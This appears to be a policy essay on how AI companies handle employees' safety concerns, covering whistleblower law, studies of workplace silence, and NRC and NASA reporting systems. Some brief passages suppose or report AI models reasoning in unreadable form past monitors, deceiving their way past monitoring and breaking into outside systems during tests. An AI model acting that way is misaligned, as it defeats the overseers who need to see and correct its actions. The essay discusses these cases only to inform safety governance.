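State officials may also have influence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure its business. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" as a corporation. If the directors had approved the dismissals for that reason, the attorneys general might have grounds to ask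 questions. But managers would normally handle a dismissal over information policy, and neither office appears to have announced an inquiry.

None of the three appears to have filed a public lawsuit by early December.

### What may staff tell an evaluator?

OpenAI has its own reasons to want frank conversations with evaluators. The company wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to "protect against blind spots". An evaluator who sees only the records a company chose to share, and cannot ask staff to explain them, may miss the same problems the company does.

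Suppose the San Francisco engineer works at OpenAI and her manager assigns her to help METR investigate a break-in. METR asks why the monitoring system missed it. She knows two reasons. The new model has an unannounced design that makes it do part of its reasoning in a form people cannot read, and executives had rejected a proposal to monitor the test more closely.

She may reveal a trade secret if she mentions the design, but if she leaves it out, METR could blame the monitoring software and recommend the wrong repair. Disclosing the rejected proposal would embarrass OpenAI without helping a competitor much. Yet a manager could label both the design and the proposal confidential.

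She could ask for permission, but OpenAI's reporting policy does not specify who may give it. Her manager might tell her to use her judgement, and the security team might decide a month later that she had used it badly. Korbak says something like this happened to him. An executive who took part in rejecting the proposal should not decide whether METR hears about it. A better choice would be someone outside the teams under investigation who answers to the board's Safety and Security Committee. That person would need to reply within a day or so, because an evaluator on a short inquiry cannot wait weeks.

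The law gives the engineer little help. All three researchers could probably have argued that they were covered employees under SB 53, since it counts some cases of a model deceiving its way past monitoring as critical safety incidents. But neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists METR as a recipient, and "employee-like access" would hardly make its staff employees. The engineer would therefore be safer reporting a catastrophic danger to the state than to METR, even though her employer had invited METR to look for such dangers.

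Korbak says OpenAI told him that it fired him for talking to METR. In most retaliation cases the worker struggles to prove the employer's real reason, but proving it might not be enough for Korbak to win, because talking to METR is not a protected report under either California law. He would have a better claim if he had also warned a manager about a specific catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and could show that the warning contributed to the decision. He could also try the courts' rule against dismissals that violate public policy, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to conversations with a private evaluator.

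OpenAI's own policy does not cover reports to evaluators either, so the conversations were acceptable only if OpenAI had authorised them as part of the job. The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI had authorised.

Legislators could close this gap by making evaluators lawful recipients of safety reports when they work under a written agreement with the developer, and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies might then invite fewer evaluators or write narrower agreements, because each evaluator would give staff another place to complain safely. That risk is smaller if the law requires outside evaluation.

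Even without a new law, a company's agreement with an evaluator could name the employees who may talk to the evaluator, the subjects that need approval, and a messaging system that keeps a record. The company could also promise not to punish an employee who tells the evaluator too much by honest mistake, since an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement can delete a file or leave a detail out of its report.

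A messaging system that kept records would also have let OpenAI check in October whether Balesni, Korbak or Wang had revealed a model's design, and let the three researchers use the same messages to defend themselves.

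## How communication inside a company affects whether staff go outside

Most people who take a concern outside their company have already raised it inside, so the company usually has at least one chance to answer. A good answer may make an outside report unnecessary, depending on the person's reason for going outside. The table lists five common reasons and what a company can do about each.

| Why an employee goes outside | What could help |
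|---|---|
| She doesn't know the reasons for a decision | An explanation that includes the evidence |
| Nobody has answered her | A reply by a fixed date |
| She thinks speaking up is useless | Proof that earlier concerns changed something, or reasons why they did not |
| She fears punishment | Protection that someone enforces |
| Leaders know about the problem and gain from ignoring it | Oversight by people those leaders do not control |

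Prompt replies and explanations can help even when a company rejects an employee's concern. An engineer who learns why her company considers an old test result good enough may still disagree, but she knows that someone looked into it. Neither does much for an employee who fears punishment, because a manager can explain a decision politely and still mark her down at her next review. And if leaders understand a danger and profit from ignoring it, a frank explanation only confirms what she suspected, and she needs a board committee, a regulator or someone else with the power to overrule those leaders.

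There is reasonable evidence that people go outside after poor answers. The evidence that good answers stop them from going is much thinner.

### How people move from inside to outside

*Whistleblowing as a protracted process. A study of UK whistleblower journeys* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) is based on notes from an advice line run by the charity Public Concern at Work. Vandekerckhove and Phillips coded 1,000 calls from 2009 and 2010 and found 868 people who had already raised a concern at least once. For each person, they recorded up to four attempts to raise the concern and who received each one.

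| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside | To a union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

About half of the callers went first to their line manager, and another 22% went to higher management. Higher management was the most common choice on the second attempt. Only 0.5% went first to the media. Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that people look for a more independent listener each time, and that they often try two or three people inside their organization before anyone outside it.

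The most common result was that nothing happened. Among callers whose notes recorded a result, only 16% thought after their first attempt that the wrongdoing had stopped or was being seriously investigated. The figure was 11% for those who had told a line manager and 53% for those who had told a regulator, though the regulator group had only 19 people.

These figures fit the idea that silence from managers leads people to report outside the company, but they do not prove it. The people who made a third attempt may have had more serious concerns, or been more stubborn, than those who stopped after one. People whose managers fixed the problem had little reason to call an advice line, so the sample overstates how often internal reports fail. Health and care workers made up 29% of the callers, and few callers worked in science or technology.

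Vandekerckhove and Phillips also cite earlier research that supports this idea. In the 1990s, Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers. Many had not thought of themselves as whistleblowers when they first spoke to a manager, and became determined to fight only after management tried to discredit or punish them. A survey of British hospital staff found that people who had followed their employer's whistleblowing procedure were more likely to go outside if it failed. A company that advertises a reporting channel and then ignores the reports may therefore be worse off than one that promised less.

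### Why many people say nothing at all

An employee who gets no answer may also give up. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time workers about problems they had not raised with their bosses. Of these, 34 (85%) remembered at least one important issue that they had felt unable to raise. Their reasons included:

- fear of a label such as "troublemaker" (30%)
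- fear of damaging relationships at work (27.5%)
- a belief that speaking would change nothing (25%)
- fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion (22.5%)
- worry about harming someone else (20%)

Fear of a bad reputation was more common than fear of formal punishment. Milliken and colleagues explain that being labelled a complainer can do an employee lasting harm. Coworkers take her questions as attacks and leave her out of discussions, which makes it harder to get her work done, and her career suffers although nobody has disciplined her. A policy against retaliation can forbid such treatment, as OpenAI's does, but an investigator would struggle to prove it.

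Some people had also learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to colleagues who spoke up. Most of those who had held back thought their co-workers knew about the same problem and were uncomfortable raising it too.

The interviewees were part-time business students at one American university, and many of their examples concerned pay or a weak colleague. Only 20% mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often AI researchers hide a danger, but the reasons for doing so are probably similar. According to NYU Stern, three later studies by Morrison and two colleagues found that people who feel powerless at work are more likely to withhold concerns. One was a laboratory experiment, which can support a causal claim better than interviews can.

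In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) looked at cases where people do speak up. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety also did more to learn, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more to learn performed better.

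Edmondson found that a team's confidence in its own ability had no separate link to learning once she took psychological safety into account, although she had also expected people to speak up more when they thought their team could make good use of what they said. In these teams, fear of embarrassment seems to have mattered more than doubts that speaking up was worthwhile. But people can be confident in their team and still doubt that an executive will listen, so a sense of futility could still matter in a dispute over a launch.

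Edmondson's findings are correlations, and teams may feel safer because they learn well. She also didn't measure whether anyone reported a problem outside the company. She cites her earlier research in hospitals, where nurses in one team said they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error. A nurse elsewhere in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Two teams in one AI company could differ just as much under the same reporting policy.

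### Do companies with more internal reports have less trouble outside?

AIWI argues that a high number of internal reports can be a good sign. It bases this on *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which found that listed American companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and fines, and paid less when they did have them.

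In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers summarise an earlier version of the study. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one. The more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits a year later and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

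This finding is also a correlation. Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers fix problems before they grow, but well-run companies may attract more reports and fewer lawsuits. The researchers found that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less, which is consistent with both explanations. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and runs Anthropic's anonymous hotline. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources issues such as harassment, and 8% concerned workplace safety, so the results may not apply to arguments about dangerous models.

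In the earlier version, Stubben and Welch also checked whether companies with more internal reports had more whistleblowing to regulators, and they found no link in either direction. This is the most relevant result, but it gets less attention. It should somewhat reassure managers who worry that a hotline will encourage staff to go to the authorities, but it does not support the claim that internal reporting keeps people from going outside. The study also measured only how much staff used the system, not whether they got a good answer.

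None of these studies compared employees who received a reasoned answer with similar employees who did not. An AI company could run that comparison by having some teams start giving written reasons for their decisions a few months before others, and surveying both groups before the others start. For now, the best argument for explaining decisions is that it takes little effort and helps the company find its mistakes.

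### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. Its engineers often disagree about whether a plant is safe enough, so it has formal procedures for raising disagreements without having to accuse a colleague of misconduct.

An NRC employee who objects to a draft document can use the non-concurrence process. If the agency has already settled its position, she can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC expects ordinary conversation with supervisors to resolve most disagreements before either process is necessary.

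A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out how a differing professional opinion works:

1. The employee describes the agency's position, her own view, and what could happen if the agency does not adopt it. She also rates how urgent and how serious the issue is, and may suggest experts to review it.
2. A program manager screens the form and may bring her together with the decision-maker to look for a quick solution. The target for this is ten business days after screening.
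3. If they don't agree, a panel of experts who are independent of the issue studies it and makes recommendations.
4. A senior manager decides and gives her the decision and the reasons for it. The target for the whole process is 135 business days.
5. If the manager orders any follow-up work, it gets a completion date, and she hears about delays.
6. She can appeal to the agency's top executive, or in some cases to the commissioners, who aim to decide within 77 business days.

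An employee who has an opinion to submit can ask the agency to publish the file when the case closes. She can also have someone else submit the opinion for her, to limit who knows her name. Contractors can submit an opinion but cannot appeal.

In one case, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected to its approval of a plant owner's requests. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making*, the panel reviewing the objections reported on 5 June 2017, a senior manager decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the staff's opinions, the report and the decision on 21 July. The group, which often criticises the NRC, could therefore examine the agency's reasoning. The group also notes that a panel has at least three members and that the person who objects may nominate only one, so that nominee cannot outvote the rest.

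People who had used the procedure mostly spoke well of it in a small survey by the NRC (2014). The agency surveyed the 12 past users who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the survey left out everyone who had resigned or retired, and unhappy users may have been more likely to leave.

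A later internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), was less favorable. It collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from surveys, interviews and written comments. The agency's tracking data confirmed complaints that cases took too long, but could not confirm or refute the other concerns, which included doubts about independence and trust.

The same year, a 100-page internal study of reprisals became public. Renee Pedersen, who had run the dissent procedures for many years, wrote it shortly before retiring. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, took it as evidence that staff were afraid to raise concerns. Utility Dive reported that an outside watchdog, the Better Government Association, had given a similar warning the previous December. So staff were still afraid, even with a careful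 procedure that included written reasons and an appeal. The agency's leaders were still looking for improvements years later, and former commissioners and staff discussed the procedures again at a 2025 workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

AI companies could copy the independent panel, the written reasons and the appeal almost unchanged. An appeal would be an addition to OpenAI's policy, which offers none when Compliance closes a safety concern. The non-concurrence process would be even more useful, because an objection to a launch matters most before the launch. But the NRC's deadlines, which add up to 135 business days, or more than six months, are far too long for a launch decision. Companies would also have to limit what they publish, because a full file might reveal a trade secret or a dangerous capability. They could publish a summary and give the full file to the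 board and an outside evaluator.

The NRC also differs from an AI company in ways that the company could not change by adopting new procedures. It does not earn money when it approves a reactor, and its staff have the legal protections of federal employees.

### How NASA collects reports from pilots

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects warnings but does not settle disputes. It was created after a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

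The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone, began to collect the reports instead.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report with a name and contact details. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the name on it, date-stamped as proof of the report. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also add reports to a public database and describe useful ones in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*.

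The FAA does not use these reports to punish the reporter unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also normally waives the fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days and meets some other conditions. A pilot who makes a mistake therefore has a personal reason to report it quickly.

People who file reports get a receipt and some protection, but they usually aren't told what happened to their own report. They can see from the alerts and the newsletter that someone reads the reports and acts on some of them. This may be enough for a pilot who wants others to know about a confusing runway sign, but it would not be enough for a researcher who wants to know why her company released a model over her objection.

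AI companies could use a system like this for near misses, such as a model that reached the internet during a test but did no damage. An independent body could collect reports of them, remove the names and warn every developer. The system might have been useful in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests.

A confidential reporting system for AI companies would be harder to run than NASA's system for aviation. Many pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a few people may have seen a particular AI test, and a description of the model could identify both the company and the reporter. The FAA can also promise not to punish pilots because it is the body that would punish them. The United States has no general AI regulator that could make such a promise, and a regulator's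 promise would not stop an employer from firing someone. Developers would have to sign an agreement not to look for the reporter or penalise honest mistakes, and someone outside the companies would have to enforce it.

### Practices an AI company could adopt

Before each major launch, the company could write a short record of its decision and share it with the staff who worked on the model. The record would cover which tests the company ran and on which version, the results, what remains uncertain, and why the company decided to go ahead. OpenAI asks employees to weigh the reasoning behind a decision they dislike, so they need to be able to see that reasoning.

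Company lawyers may object that a written record could become evidence in a lawsuit. Stubben and Welch mention the same worry about reporting systems, whose records a court can demand. The risk is real, but a company that doesn't want to write down its reasons for a launch should probably reconsider the launch. A record can also help the company by showing that it took a warning seriously.

Anyone who objects could attach a short dissent to the record, as NRC staff can with a draft. The person approving the launch would have to answer it in writing before signing. This would stop objections from getting lost between teams and leaders from claiming later that nobody had raised any. Some employees won't want their name on a dissent, so they should be able to have someone else submit it.

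The record should also name the person who made the decision. In its dispute with Timnit Gebru over her paper, Google never named the people whose objections it relied on. Reviewers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but someone has to take responsibility for the decision and answer questions about it. Employees also need to know who decided so that they can appeal to someone else.

The deadline for answering a concern should depend on the launch date, because a 30-day limit is useless if the model comes out tomorrow. The company could promise to acknowledge an urgent concern the same day and answer it before release. If it can't answer in time, a senior person outside the launch team should either postpone the release or write down why it is safe to proceed without an answer. Less urgent concerns could have a limit of a few weeks. Anthropic also lets staff ask informally whether something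 might breach its safety rules. Whoever answers an informal question like this should say plainly that no investigation has begun.

Companies could publish yearly figures on the concerns they receive, as the NRC does for formal dissents. Harrison warns that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it does not measure how well a procedure works. More useful figures would be how long answers took, how many concerns changed a decision, and how many people left within a year of raising one. When there are only a few cases, the company should give the details to the board and publish broader figures, so nobody can identify the people who raised concerns.

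A target of zero internal reports would be a mistake, because it is easy to reach if employees don't know about the reporting system or are afraid to use it. Stubben and Welch write in an article republished by NAVEX Global (2018) that many executive teams told compliance officers their goal was zero reports.

Staff also need clear rules about outside contact, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, at least one of whom says he was given the reasons only orally. The NRC lets employees discuss an open dissent in detail with its expert advisory committees, even at public meetings, if they coordinate with management first and protect restricted information. They must also make clear that the view is their own and that the agency has not made a final decision. An AI company could let staff speak to a third-party evaluator on similar terms. An engineer could then tell METR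 that she had objected to a test without implying that the company agreed with her.

The rules should also state that an employee may contact a regulator or legislator at any time, whether or not she has finished the internal process. The NRC's directive and OpenAI's policy both keep outside contact separate from the internal process in this way.

### A skipped test, handled well and badly

Suppose the San Francisco engineer finds no record on Tuesday of a biological-weapons test for a model due out on Thursday. The launch document describes testing as complete. She writes to her manager and to the executive whose name is on the launch record.

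If the company handles this well, the executive replies within an hour and asks the testing team for the log. By the afternoon it is clear that each of two teams thought the other had run the test. The executive postpones the launch until Monday, and a reviewer from outside both teams checks the new result. On Friday the engineer receives a short note:

- Nobody had run the test, because the handover between the teams did not say who was responsible.
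- The testing team has now run it on the final model, and the result is within the company's limit.
- The executive has approved release on Monday and has added her concern to the launch record.
- From next month, nobody can mark a test as complete without attaching its log.
- If she disagrees, she can appeal to the board's safety committee before Monday.

She now knows what went wrong, who decided what, and where to go if she is unsatisfied. She may still tell California's Attorney General that the company nearly broke its own safety framework, and the company should not try to stop her. But she has much less reason to think that only an outsider can get the problem fixed.

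The executive might instead have found a test on an earlier version of the model and decided it was good enough. A good reply would explain how the two versions differ and why the difference should not affect the result. If the engineer still disagreed, someone independent could read her dissent before the launch. She might still be overruled, but she would know that the decision-maker had understood her argument.

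If the company handles the concern badly, her manager replies, "It's covered." She asks for the log, and he tells her not to hold up the launch. The company releases the model on Thursday. On Friday she writes to the hotline, and hotline staff acknowledge her report the following week. Six weeks later, she receives one sentence saying the review has ended. By then, her manager has stopped inviting her to launch meetings.

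An employee has asked three times whether anyone ran a test, and she still cannot tell. Her position at work has worsened, and she has every reason to try the Attorney General or a journalist. The log may have existed all along under a different name. If so, the company has turned a filing error into a whistleblowing case because nobody spent ten minutes looking for the file.

The manager might also have ordered the false entry himself. In that case, a warm and detailed reply would be the most dangerous response, because it could keep her quiet until after the launch. She could protect herself by asking to see the log and not accepting a description of it. If he won't show it to her, she should go straight to someone he doesn't control.

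### When talk delays or pacifies

Companies can use discussion to wear employees down. Each meeting may seem like progress while the launch date gets closer. An employee who has had a friendly conversation with the chief executive may then feel disloyal writing to a regulator. Sam Altman appeared to agree with Daniel Kokotajlo about safety in 2023, but Kokotajlo says little changed as a result.

The people Harrison interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard and answered. That is a decent reason, but even a sincere procedure would mainly make staff feel better about losing if it never changed anything, and they would eventually notice. A company should therefore check how often a concern leads to a new test, a delay or a different decision. Many concerns are mistaken,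 so not every one needs to lead to a change, but a company that finds none ever has should ask why.

An employee who waits for an answer can also lose her legal rights. The NRC's target of 135 business days comes to at least 189 calendar days, so someone at a listed company with a similar procedure could miss the 180-day limit for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint by waiting for the result. No internal policy should require staff to finish the process before they contact a lawyer or the authorities.

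### Whether reporting inside is dangerous

Even a confidential internal report can reveal who made it. Vandekerckhove and Phillips point out that most people who use a confidential channel, such as a hotline or an audit team, have already told a manager about the problem. When an investigation begins, the manager can easily guess who prompted it. Vandekerckhove and Phillips advise investigators to assume that others know the reporter's identity and to warn the reporter of this. An AI employee who wants to stay anonymous should therefore consider using the hotline before asking questions in a meeting.

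In research cited by AIWI, people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases. This figure leaves out everyone who reported internally and suffered no retaliation, so it cannot show that internal reporting "may actually increase" the risk, as AIWI says.

Suppose 1,000 workers report a problem, 900 only inside their companies and 100 outside. If companies retaliate against 10% of each group, internal reporters will make up 90 of the 100 retaliation cases, although everyone faced the same risk. If companies instead retaliate against 20% of those who go outside, internal reporters will still make up 82% of the cases (90 of 110), although their risk is half as high.

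These proportions are realistic. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite a study of Australian public servants in which 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there. In their own sample, 89.6% of first attempts were internal. A figure of just over 90% is therefore roughly what we would expect if internal and external reporters faced similar risks. To work out an individual's risk, a researcher would need to follow people who reported internally and count how many suffered for it.

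Reporting internally can still be risky. In 331 of the 868 cases, the advice-line notes mention how management treated the caller after a first attempt to raise a concern. Of those 331 callers, 29% had lost their jobs, 64% had suffered other retaliation, and only 7% had received support. Even if nobody in the other cases was dismissed, about 11% of all callers lost their jobs after raising a concern once. These figures don't measure the ordinary risk, because people tend to call an advice line when things have gone badly, but they are a good reason to get legal advice early.

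Dismissals rose to 37% of the recorded responses after a second attempt to raise a concern and 44% after a third. Some earlier research found that people who go outside the company suffer more retaliation, possibly because by then they have usually reported inside several times and relations with their managers have broken down. A clear answer to the first report might protect the employee as well as the company, though nobody has tested this directly.

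### When few outside complaints mean fear

A company with no leaks and no reports to regulators may have addressed its employees' concerns, or it may have frightened them into silence. Before 2024, outsiders could not tell which was true of OpenAI, where former staff kept quiet about agreements that threatened their equity. Having few internal reports is also ambiguous, since most of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept something from their bosses.

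Companies should not reward managers for reducing outside complaints, because managers can do that by threatening staff as well as by solving problems, and threats are often quicker. Companies would do better to judge managers on whether they answered concerns before the relevant decision was final and whether the people who raised those concerns would do so again.

An anonymous survey run by an outside organisation could ask staff whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year, and why. If many say they didn't know whom to ask or never got a reply, the company can improve its communication. If they say they feared for their jobs, more explanations from the same managers will not help. Former staff who left recently could answer the same questions more freely, unless the company has made them promise not to criticise it.
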